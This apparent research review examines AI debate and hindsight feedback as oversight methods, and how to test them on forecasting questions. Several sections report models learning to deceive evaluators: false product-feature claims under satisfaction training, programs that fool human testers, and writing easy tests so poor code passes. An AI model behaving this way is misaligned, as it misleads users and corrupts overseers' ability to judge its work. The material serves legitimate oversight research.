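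Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the resolution of the cheapest one isn't listed. Buying a suitable set at the lowest price scores 1, buying an unsuitable one scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0. The adviser says the cheapest set has 8K, which leaves the customer 95% sure that it does. The foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If only three in ten such sets have 8K, an accurate simulator gives a hindsight value of 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. If the adviser had admitted that the resolution isn't listed and the customer had bought nothing, both values would have been 0. The false assurance therefore earns a higher reward than the admission under immediate feedback, but a lower one under hindsight feedback.

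Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't need to be accurate, because its mistakes don't depend on what the adviser says, so the adviser has no incentive to distort them. This seems only partly reassuring. If the simulator wrongly predicts that six in ten such sets have 8K, the false assurance scores 0.20 and wins again. The adviser can't cause the simulator's mistakes, but training can still teach it to give advice that the simulator overrates. A simulator that doesn't account for problems behind old walls would approve the cheap renovation budget, just as the judge did.

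They also show that ending the simulation after *N* steps causes an error of at most γ^(*N*+1)/(1 − γ) times the gap between the best and worst possible reward in a single step. With γ = 0.9 and 50 steps, that limit is about 0.05 times the gap. With γ = 0.99, which suits harms that matter almost as much next year as today, it is about 60 times the gap, so a short simulation guarantees little about slow failures.

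### Shopping, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. The customer had three options, each with a price and eight features. The adviser could see the full descriptions, some of which left a feature unspecified, while the customer had to ask about them. The advisers were small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose which of two advisers had given better service. The researchers collected 11,000 such comparisons for each task.

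The simulated customer compared the advisers either as soon as it had chosen what to buy (immediate feedback) or after learning whether the purchase met its requirement (partial hindsight). On a scale from −1 to 1, the shopping adviser trained with immediate feedback had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 but a true utility of −0.71, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. Partial hindsight lowered the rating to 0.41 and raised the utility to 0.18. When the adviser's own smaller model ran the simulation, utility was still 0.12. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility for restaurant and course advice.

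The researchers then recruited 200 people for ten shopping scenarios and randomly assigned half to each of two advisers. Participants rated the advice from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

| Training feedback | First rating | Second rating | True utility | Regret rate |
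|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings are almost identical, so an experimenter who looked only at these would have judged the two advisers equally good. Feedback on a real chatbot shows a related problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that Claude.ai conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received thumbs-up ratings more often than average, though some of those users may have wanted to defer to the AI.

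Partial hindsight also can't correct misleading advice about the options a customer didn't choose, because it covers only the chosen one. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them. The adviser trained with hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one and called it the only suitable option. The customer would later learn that its racks were adjustable, but not that the cheaper model had them too.

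In all of these experiments, a single adviser spoke to the customer without an opponent, so they did not test debate. The adviser could also read most of the answers in the product description from the start. A second AI with the same description could have quoted it to refute many of the false claims immediately. The shopping results show that the timing of feedback can change what a model learns, but not whether debate would fail in the same way.

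*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up using the same shopping task, compared cases where the product description ruled out the desired feature with cases where it left the feature unspecified. When the description ruled it out, Llama-3-8B still claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases before training on immediate satisfaction and 67.9% after. When the feature was unspecified, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also compared the model's claims with its own probability estimates, and concluded that the change came mostly from claims that no longer matched the estimates, rather than from less accurate estimates.

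### Human judges and the 2024 experiment

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was for a time the best-known evidence that models learn to fool human judges. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's approval or on an automatic imitation of it. The researchers trained one model to answer and argue about the kind of story questions used in debate experiments, and another to write programs. To imitate a hurried human tester, they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. People then had three minutes to assess each story answer and ten minutes to assess each program.

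After training, the share of answers that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Their acceptance rate for wrong story answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the experiment and from 46.7% to 70.2% in another. For wrong programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Some of these programs passed all three to five tests that an evaluator had written, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first. Bugs like these resemble the late flaw in the selection example because they survive every check the judge thinks to run.

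The evidence from the story experiments has since weakened considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the training code cut the stories so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the model couldn't have found the answer. The automatic judge that gave the reward never saw the story, so in those cases the model could gain reward only by sounding convincing. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran one of the two story experiments with a newer model, gave both the model and its judge the full stories, and made a few other changes. Accuracy then rose during training from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

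They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strongly that incentive affects models in ordinary training. That seems right, and the experiment is now better evidence about a broken reward than about RLHF in general. It is still relevant to claims that can only be proved false later, because the judge of such a claim lacks the decisive evidence even when the code works. The mathematics training by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues is firmer evidence of models exploiting a weak AI judge.

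### The case against rewarding outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA* that training on outcomes, real or simulated, can be more dangerous than training on early approval, even if that approval is unreliable. Their concern is multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting errors in how it is given instead of doing the task well. In the multi-step form, the model follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which would earn the reward alone.

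In the clearest example, a model first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the score for the code also reinforces the choices the model made when writing the tests. The model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, followed by poor code that passed them. Its reward was high, but it did badly on separate, thorough tests. Waiting for the outcome did not help, because the model had influenced how the outcome would be measured.

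In MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), each step receives only its own immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer estimates this without seeing what the step led to. The code's score therefore no longer reinforces writing easy tests. With the same feedback at each step, the MONA model received less measured reward than the ordinary model but wrote better code.

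Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing the approval on a rollout, one run of a process forward from a fixed starting point. In a simulated lending task, a frozen model continued from the trained model's action, and the result of the frozen model's decision determined the approval. The trained model learned to steer the frozen model toward decisions that scored well for a forbidden reason.

They present this as a warning about hindsight feedback, including the kind Liang and colleagues propose. The simulated customer in the shopping experiments also reads the adviser's words before acting, so the adviser can influence the outcome through the customer. That influence is harmless, and even desirable, when the score measures what the customer wanted, but it becomes dangerous when the score can be gamed. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a person's expectations or the measurement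 of results is easier to corrupt. Expectations are clearly easier to corrupt when the product is a television with a stated resolution, but the measurement looks easier to corrupt when an AI runs a company's accounts and also prepares the profit figures that determine its reward.

Farquhar and colleagues rank sources of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is the overseer's judgment of whether the action would help them finish the task personally. Next is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be if the AI carries on, which the researchers expect will often be the best choice. Further down are delegation to a stronger predictor, then simulations, and finally the real outcome. A debate verdict probably belongs near the middle, since the judge predicts the result with help from stronger systems.

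Under the safer options, an overseer who approves only plans that make sense in advance will also reject good plans that nobody understands yet, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players before helping it win. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. MONA also cannot stop single-step reward hacking, in which one bad action wins approval by itself, as when a plan persuades the judge in a single debate and fails a year later. For such cases, the researchers suggest scalable oversight, the family of methods that includes debate. MONA would therefore depend on debate, or something like it, to help overseers foresee late failures.

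The objection is to using outcomes as rewards. If experimenters record outcomes but keep them out of training, training does not reward the model for gaming them.

### What an opponent adds

A flaw that can only be proved later is harder to expose than a false claim about a television. The opponent has to know about the flaw and convince the judge that it exists before either of them can prove it.

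In some training set-ups, one model plays both sides. If it deliberately hides a weakness when answering, it can probably find that weakness when opposing. But training can also reinforce a flawed answer without any deliberate hiding. The low renovation budget becomes more common in the model's answers because it keeps winning approval, whether or not the model has learned to link it with problems behind walls. If the model hasn't learned that link, an opponent trained from the same model may miss the problem too.

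The opponent can sometimes weaken a claim without knowing the outcome. If the listing doesn't give the television's resolution, the opponent can't show that the set lacks 8K, but it can show that the adviser has no basis for saying it has 8K. For a renovation budget, the opponent can tell the judge how often renovations of similar houses ran into hidden problems, which helps the sound budget because it allows for them. This argument is less useful when sound and unsound answers look alike, because a general warning then counts against both.

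Suppose an opponent can reliably expose 60 of the 100 late-failing answers. The other 40 still win approval 95% of the time, compared with 85% for sound answers. After ten rounds, late-failing answers make up about 13% of the sound and late-failing answers combined, compared with 28% without an opponent. That is a large improvement, but those 40 started at 5%, so their share is still growing. If the opponent also raises unfounded fears that reduce approval of sound answers to 80%, the share reaches about 22%.

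The opponent may raise unfounded fears, because it is also rewarded at the verdict, and a false warning that convinces the judge earns as much reward as a true one. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues report that in a separate training experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026, the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms of mathematical solutions, even though a judge can check such criticisms before giving a verdict.

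Adding judges may not help much either. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues in which a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggest that diverse juries may reduce the risk. Diversity should help when jurors miss different things, but when a flaw has not yet appeared, they all lack the same evidence.

Experimenters can find out which of the opponent's two tasks failed by saving the full debates and comparing them with what later went wrong. Suppose a renovation runs over budget because of rotten beams. If nobody mentioned hidden damage, the opponent probably didn't know to look for it, and better information or a stronger model might help. If the opponent warned of hidden damage and the judge approved the budget anyway, a stronger opponent may do no better, and experimenters should look at how the judge weighs warnings that nobody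 can yet confirm.

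## How far argument can settle the outcome of a long process

An opponent may miss a flaw because it debates poorly, and a judge may carelessly ignore a good warning. Theorists have asked what debate could achieve if the debaters played perfectly and the judge answered simple questions reliably. Their results help a tester decide which claims are worth debating, because improving the debaters won't help with a claim that ideal debaters couldn't settle.

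Ideal debaters can settle where a long process ends if every step follows a known rule. If any step involves chance, they can at most settle how likely an outcome is, and only if the judge can check the probability of a single step.

### Halving a million steps

Irving and colleagues describe a way to debate the result of a process far too long for the judge to follow. Suppose a computer model simulates a reservoir for a million minutes, or almost two years, updating the water level for each minute. The model reads each minute's rainfall from a file, so it gives the same answer every time. Alice says the level will end at 12.0 metres. Bob has run the model and got 9.4 metres.

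Alice must now state the level at minute 500,000. She says 10.1 metres, which is correct, so her error is in the second half, and Bob picks that half. She then gives 11.3 metres for minute 750,000. Bob's run shows 9.8, so he picks the stretch between minutes 500,000 and 750,000. The disputed stretch always starts from a correct level and ends at a false one, so at least one step inside it must be wrong. Each round halves the stretch. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, about 20 rounds reduce a million minutes to one, and the judge works out that minute by hand.

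The judge never runs the model, but must be able to check several things:

- The starting level is the one given in the question.
- Each state that Alice gives is complete. If the level also depends on whether a gate is open, she must say so, or she could later blame a gap on something she left out.
- The rainfall for the disputed minute matches the file.
- The model's rule, applied to the level at the start of that minute, does or does not give the level Alice stated for the end.

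This requires very little work from the judge. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for logic circuits. If a circuit with *s* gates can compute the answer, some debate requires the judge to read at most log(*s*) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. Bob, however, must know which half is false. In the reservoir example, he knows because he ran the whole model himself.

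If the debate were about a real reservoir over the next two years, the judge could check the starting level with a gauge, but nobody would have the rainfall data for those years yet. The debaters could settle what the model predicts for an assumed pattern of rain, but not whether that rain will fall.

### Why chance breaks the method

Suppose the question is what usually happens when someone tosses a fair coin 100 times, and Alice presents a run of 100 heads. Bob knows this is absurd, since the chance of it is less than 1 in 10^30 and about 96% of runs contain between 40 and 60 heads. But he can't show this by repeatedly halving the run until a single toss is left to dispute. Whichever toss he picks, the judge will accept it, because a fair coin can land heads. Irving and colleagues point out that whenever steps are random, a dishonest debater can choose the random outcomes in this way, so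 that every step is plausible but the whole sequence is extremely improbable.

One of the three repairs they discuss is to fix the random seed, the number from which a computer generates all its "random" choices, as part of the question. The process is then deterministic, so halving works again. But they doubt that real agents could learn to play this version well, especially when the process is chaotic, so that tiny early differences grow into large ones.

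A single seed also gives only one possible future. To debate how likely a flood is, Alice and Bob could number a million seeds and argue about how many lead to a flood. Alice would state the count for each half of the seeds, Bob would pick a half she had miscounted, and they would repeat this for about 20 rounds until one seed remained. Another 20 rounds would find the false step in that seed's run. About 40 rounds could settle the share of the model's runs that end in a flood, provided that Bob could count the floods in any batch of seeds. Irving and colleagues list this requirement as a general difficulty with statistical questions. Even if Bob could meet it, the debate would establish only the model's probability of a flood, and the model might not match the real weather.

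Another fix is to let Bob point to a measure that changes implausibly over time. In the coin example, he could ask the judge to count the heads. Irving and colleagues don't believe such a measure always exists. If a single storm in two years decides whether the reservoir overflows, Alice can invent that storm and leave the rest of the weather unchanged. Total rainfall, the number of wet days and the average water level may all look normal.

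Bob could also present another run, equally plausible at each step, in which the reservoir doesn't overflow. This would show the judge that a single run can't settle the question. But a dishonest Bob could do the same to an honest Alice, because almost any typical run has a plausible alternative that ends differently. Irving and colleagues left this problem open in 2018.

### Debating the probability of each step

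Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, solve part of it by taking the choice of noise away from Alice. Each step has a yes-or-no result, and the debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice states the probability that the next step comes out "yes", given everything that has happened so far.
2. Alice and Bob each choose a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole number from the sum.
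3. If the result is no larger than Alice's stated probability, the step counts as "yes".
4. Bob may object to the probability. The debate then stops, and the judge samples that one step many times. Alice loses if her figure is too far from the average of the samples, and wins if it is close.

If Bob never objects, the result of the last step is the verdict. For a coin toss, Alice states that the probability of heads is 0.5. If she then chooses 0.83 and Bob chooses 0.42, the sum is 1.25. Dropping the whole number leaves 0.25, which is below 0.5, so the toss counts as heads. As long as Bob chooses at random, the result is random whatever Alice does. To get 100 heads, she would have to state probabilities close to 1, and Bob would object at the first toss.

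"Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater and the judge can both do their part with a feasible amount of computation. The honest debater does only modestly more work than the process requires, whereas the original theory gave both debaters unlimited computing power. The guarantee covers questions where the process ends in "yes" with a probability above two thirds or below one third, so it excludes a forecast whose true probability is 50%. The honest side wins debates on the covered questions at least 60% of the time, and taking the majority verdict of repeated debates makes the result more reliable.

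The result also requires that small errors in the steps have little effect at the end. If no step's probability is off by more than some small amount, the final probability must be off by less than *K* times that amount. In a survey example from Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, *K* is low for the average because small errors in individual answers hardly change it. But if the question is whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, a single error reverses the result. The judge's work grows with *K*², so the method saves effort only when *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps. In the protocol as written, even when *K* is 1, the judge's last check takes about 20 million samples of the disputed step and tolerates an error of only 1 in 600. These constants come from a proof, and a practical version might need far fewer samples.

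That check also assumes that someone can repeat the step. The paper's main example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice says there is a three-in-four chance that a person would find a serious flaw in a particular study. If Bob objects, the experimenters ask many people and check whether about three quarters of them find one. A factory could similarly test a thousand identical valves. But nobody can repeat next March's election from the same starting point. For a step like that, the judge could only ask many people how likely they think it is. The debate would then settle what those people would forecast, not whether they are right. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open how to handle a source of judgments that is wrong on some questions.

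*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows mathematically that, because small errors are tolerated, Alice can tilt many probabilities slightly in the same direction without losing the debate or noticeably changing the verdict. Someone reading the debate could learn a little from each tilt about a hidden matter unrelated to the question, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. So when people use debates as advice, a debate that reaches a sound verdict on one forecast can still change their beliefs about other things. Holland, Zhu and Xue suggest that Bob also check for discrepancies that persist over several rounds.

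### Flaws that neither side can find

In both methods, Bob knows which step to attack. If he knows only that Alice's final answer is wrong, he has to guess in each round which half of the remaining steps contains the error. Finding a single false step among a million takes 20 rounds, so he will guess right every time in roughly one debate in a million.

Barnes and Christiano call arguments with such hidden errors obfuscated and describe a simple way to make one. Alice picks a supporting claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues for that claim, treats it as established and picks another. If her answer is wrong, she has probably collected several unrefuted false claims after ten or twenty rounds, and she can use them to defend almost anything.

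The judge can't easily tell an obfuscated argument from an honest one, because almost every step in the obfuscated argument is correct. In both cases one debater says that an error is unlikely and the other says that there must be one somewhere. Barnes and Christiano found that they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. The honest arguments were also long. Two of them had about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single small claim to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge should trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive several flaws. They believe many important decisions have no supporting argument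 of either kind.

Forecasts can produce the same pattern without any dishonesty. Suppose a city plans to open a metro line on 1 June, and Alice supports the date with a list of 100 tasks, each of which she sincerely expects to be finished on time. Bob knows that such lines usually open late, but not which task will slip. More computing power could eventually find the factors of a large number, but it may not identify the late task, because the cause of the delay may not exist yet.

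### Estimating doubt instead of locating it

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice chooses one subclaim to split further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. After a fixed number of rounds, the human judge decides the last small claim directly. Alice is rewarded for being right about the direction of Bob's error, and her reward grows with its size. In the earlier rounds, his error is the gap between his probability for a claim and the probability implied by his later estimates for its parts.

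Suppose Alice hides one false claim among ten, and neither she nor Bob knows which it is. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw among ten claims again in the next round, he is off by about 0.01. Alice gains very little because she can't find the flaw either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any dishonest strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that limits her average gain in this way and doesn't need much more computation than hers. The computation required rises exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small.

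To be sure of winning, an honest Alice must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and her argument must be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance of ρε of being wrong. For example, suppose the claim is that most studies find that a drug works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ = 4. If each favourable study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of being wrong, even if the mistakes are correlated. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected a definition of stability that had led to an error in the main theorem.

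If the only honest argument is unstable, Alice loses even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer kind of mistake, since the judge couldn't tell her argument from an obfuscated one. The honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote would probably lose this way, because an error in any one of their many claims could undermine them.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) simplifies the procedure so that Bob no longer estimates anything, and it shows the procedure's limits. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is more sensitive than the agreed ρ, in which case she loses, or picks one of her subclaims at random according to a formula. If her original claim is false, he catches her with a probability of at least 1/ρ^*d*, where *d* is the number of rounds. In the drug example with one round, that minimum is one in four. But suppose Alice says that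 50 of 99 studies support the drug. A single error among the 50 would overturn the majority, so ρ is 50, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure.

The paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better on such arguments if it can only question the human judge and uses no other information about how the judge decides. Better debate rules therefore won't overcome the weakness of a long chain of fragile steps unless they use additional information about the judge or the problem.

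### A forecast with a hundred steps

These results apply to forecasts such as the metro line opening on 1 June, which requires all 100 tasks to finish on time. If the tasks are independent and each has a 99.9% chance of finishing on time, the line has a 90% chance of opening on that date. If each has a 99% chance, the line has only a 37% chance. To tell these two cases apart, a judge would have to distinguish 99.9% from 99% for an ordinary task such as certifying the escalators. Among 1,000 comparable tasks, about 1 would be late at the higher figure and about 10 at the lower, and few judges have records of that many comparable tasks.

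Doubly-efficient debate would not save the judge any work here. Raising every task's probability from 99.9% to 100% would add almost ten percentage points to the final probability, so *K* is at least 95, well above 10, the square root of the number of tasks. Under the newer protocols, ρ is 100, and a random check would find a single false task one time in a hundred. Grouping the tasks into ten stages of ten doesn't help, because two rounds with ρ = 10 also give a one-in-a-hundred chance of finding it. If the argument's ρ exceeds the agreed limit, Alice loses with it even if the line is almost certain to open on time.

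She could look for a more robust argument. Suppose she says that 24 of 30 comparable metro lines opened on schedule, and that a majority is enough to support her. If no more than 15 actually did, at least 9 of her 24 examples are false. Checking one at random would then expose a false example at least 37.5% of the time, and ten independent checks would expose at least one more than 99% of the time. She could also change the plan by adding three spare months to the schedule. The line could then open on time even if several tasks ran late, so her argument for the date would no longer depend on every task finishing on time.

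Both arguments now depend mostly on questions that already have answers, such as when each of the 30 lines opened and how much spare time the schedule contains. This matters because prover-estimator debate guarantees success only to a prover who knows the answer to every subclaim. Nobody knows whether the escalators will pass inspection in April, but someone can find out how often similar escalators have passed. So the debaters can settle what the records imply about the chance of opening on time, though people may still disagree about which lines are comparable.

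Shared causes are a further problem. The 2025 version of the prover-estimator paper proposed making arguments stable by supporting each subclaim with a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence. It acknowledged that no questions to the judge can verify this independence. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* examines that difficulty, which matters for forecasts because their evidence often isn't independent. Suppose a retailer claims that at least 60 of its 100 new shops will break even, and each has a 75% chance. If the shops succeed or fail independently, the claim is more than 99.9% likely to be true. But suppose there is a 20% chance of a recession, in which each shop has only a 35% chance, and otherwise each has an 85% chance. Each shop still has a 75% chance overall, but the claim is now only about 80% likely to be true.

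Judges can also share mistakes. In most of the theory, the correct answer to the smallest question is defined as whatever the human judge would say, so a shared bias affects the result. If people rate each metro task at 99.5% when the true figure is 98.5%, the forecast is 61% when it should be 22%, and neither debater gains by correcting the error.

Chen, Kalai and Xi made some progress on this problem in 2026. As *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes it, their method uses a single AI with no opponent, and one version works for computations whose result stays the same even if the judge answers a small share of the questions wrongly. That would help with scattered mistakes but not with the metro forecast, where the same optimism affects every task.

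### When a debater should win by admitting ignorance

If the best available answer is that nobody can tell, a debater who says so and justifies it should be able to win. If debaters didn't have to justify it, "we can't know" would be a safe answer to every question.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with a board game and a debate limited to 100 moves. Alice says the game will last too long for the debate to show who wins. To test this, she and Bob play the game, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, the debate could show who wins. If he can't, Alice has shown that the answer depends on moves beyond the limit.

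Professional games of Go rarely last more than 400 moves, but people have constructed artificial ones that last more than 10^47. Alice has to do more than show that such long games exist, because they are irrelevant if one player can force a win without entering them. Similarly, a debater can always name some distant event that might upset a forecast, such as an earthquake that delays the metro line. To justify saying that the outcome can't be known, the debater has to show that such events are likely enough to change the answer.

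For a forecast, admitting ignorance usually means defending a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. If 60% of comparable lines opened on time, Alice might say that nothing known about this one justifies moving far from 60%. Bob can defeat her by producing evidence that does, such as a signed report that the tunnels are already finished. If he uses all his turns without finding any, she should win. Answering 50% would be a poor way to admit ignorance here, because it ignores how often comparable lines opened on time.

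Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. If the judge is still switching sides near the end, the debate has not converged, and a verdict at that point depends largely on who spoke last.

Experimenters can easily see when debaters admit ignorance too often, because they can count the debates that end that way. If 80 of every 100 do, debate isn't helping much, whether or not the admissions are justified. Admitting ignorance too rarely is harder to notice. If Alice gives a confident answer when she should have said that nobody can tell, and Bob can't undermine it, the debate looks just like one in which her confidence was justified. Irving and colleagues warn that nobody may know how often this happens.

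Later outcomes can reveal some overconfidence. If judges assigned a 95% probability to each of 100 unrelated claims and only 70 came true, the debaters claimed to know more than they did, or the judges believed them too readily. Outcomes can also show when admissions of ignorance were unjustified. If a simple statistical model, given the same information, consistently beats the base rate on questions the debaters called unanswerable, then that information helped predict the answers and the debaters failed to see how.

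## Testing debate on forecasting questions

Forecasting questions are probably the easiest uncheckable claims on which to test debate. Public websites already carry thousands of them, with written rules for deciding the answers, and events supply those answers whether or not anyone is running an experiment. A test has seven steps:

1. Choose questions with clear rules for resolving them.
2. Decide whether to use live questions or past ones.
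3. Fix what the debaters and the judge may read.
4. Assign each debater a side, or let the debaters state probabilities.
5. Record the judge's probability before and after the debate.
6. Wait for the outcomes, or unseal them if the events have already happened.
7. Score the judge.

### Clear rules and wrong resolutions

A usable question needs an event, a deadline and a way of deciding what happened. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected past questions from five forecasting sites for *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. They stored each question with its background, its resolution rule and the dates when it opened, when forecasting was due to close and when the answer came. One question was whether SpaceX's Starship would lift off before 1 May 2023. Under the rule, the rocket had to leave the launchpad intact and under its own power by the end of 30 April. It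 did so on 20 April and exploded a few minutes later. Without the rule, debaters could have disputed whether that flight counted as a liftoff.

Someone still has to apply the rule. Many questions come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes how two of these markets settle their contracts. At Kalshi, staff check the outcome against a source named in advance and send unclear cases to a committee. Polymarket uses a system that accepts a proposed answer unless someone challenges it within a set period of at most two days. People challenge about 1.5% of proposals, and a vote settles those cases.

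Some questions are still resolved incorrectly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially, and that one automatic method of resolving machine-written questions had an error rate of 1% to 5%. Error rates like these matter when judges are confident. Suppose a judge gives 95% to events that happen 95% of the time, for an expected Brier score of 0.0475. If 3% of the questions are resolved incorrectly, that score rises to about 0.072, and a judge who said 92% would score slightly better than the judge who gave the correct probability of 95%.

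Two people who have not read the debates should therefore resolve each question separately, and the experimenters should decide in advance what to do when the two people disagree. AI can do some of this work. Kota had three small or older models resolve 1,189 Kalshi questions from search results. Voting independently, they matched Kalshi's answer 83% of the time. When they discussed the question first, accuracy fell to about 76%, which Kota attributes to confidently wrong models persuading the others. All three agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 98% of those. A team could accept those answers automatically and have people resolve the remaining questions.

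### Live questions and past ones

A question is live if nobody can know the answer when the debate takes place. ForecastBench, a public benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses live questions. According to Epoch AI, it takes some questions from prediction markets, generates others from databases of things like share prices, and scores the forecasts as answers arrive. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four AI models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. Before each match, every model searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and placed an imaginary $100 bet. The betting odds provided a human standard for comparison. The models did not debate, but researchers could use the same setup to test debate by replacing each model with two debaters and a judge.

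Live questions rule out leakage almost by definition, but they take time to resolve. Halawi and colleagues' questions took 42 days on average, while retrospective questions can be scored the same day.

Because past questions are convenient to test on, some AI forecasters have stronger evidence from them than from live questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims about AI forecasters, gives the example of AIA Forecaster. On past questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.108 (lower is better), against 0.111 for the median of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Its live test covered only 64 markets, which its developers said were too few to distinguish its accuracy from that of the market price.

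The sensible plan is probably to develop the procedure on past questions and then run it once, unchanged, on live ones. *ForecastGym* (2026) is a benchmark designed to be both live and replayable. If a team testing debate also saves every document the debaters could read on the day of the test, it can rerun the test later with a different protocol, as long as it uses the same models. A newer model's training data might include the outcomes.

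### How outcomes leak into past questions

#### Through training data

Developers publish a training cutoff for most models, the date when the training text supposedly ends. Paleka and colleagues treat these dates as rough guides. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no information on when the American and Chinese presidents had met in 2023. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

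A faint memory of the outcome is enough to spoil a test. Suppose a judge with no memory of the outcome would give 40% to an event that did happen, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a half-remembered headline moves the judge halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score improves to 0.09. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that, in general, a leak that moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth removes a fraction *w*(2 − *w*) of the Brier score. Moving the forecast halfway therefore gives 75% of the improvement that knowing the answer would give, and moving it three tenths of the way gives 51%.

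Zhang and Stadie show that the usual check for leakage, whether a model scores better on events before its cutoff than on events after it, doesn't work. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older of these questions. A model's training data is more informative about the world just after its cutoff than about the world a year later, and no analysis of the scores alone can separate this legitimate advantage from leakage.

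Experimenters can still use past questions if they audit the model for leakage. The audit needs some outside information, and Zhang and Stadie describe two ways to supply it. If the cutoff date is reliable, experimenters can look for a sudden jump in error at that date, because legitimate knowledge fades gradually while memorised outcomes stop abruptly. They can also use a control model whose training ended before any of the events. Suppose the model under test has a Brier score of 0.14 before its cutoff and 0.20 after, while the control goes from 0.19 to 0.23 on the same questions. The control's rise of 0.04 is the effect of time passing, so the other 0.02 of the tested model's rise is leakage, and without leakage its earlier score would have been 0.16. A control too weak to benefit from recent knowledge would make the leak look larger than it is. Using these methods, Zhang and Stadie found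 one clear sign of leakage in leading models, and no significant leakage at the cutoff in five models that had looked suspicious on the usual check.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows is a poor substitute. Carro and colleagues instructed some AI judges to rely only on an assigned belief and the arguments, not on general knowledge. This instruction suited their study of how judges change their minds, but Zhang and Stadie cite evidence that such instructions don't stop models from recalling past outcomes.

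#### Through search

Many retrospective tests let models search the web with a date filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked this kind of filter on about 390 resolved questions, fetching roughly 100 pages for each with the filter set to the day the question opened. For 41% of the questions, Google returned at least one page that gave away the answer. DuckDuckGo did so for 55%.

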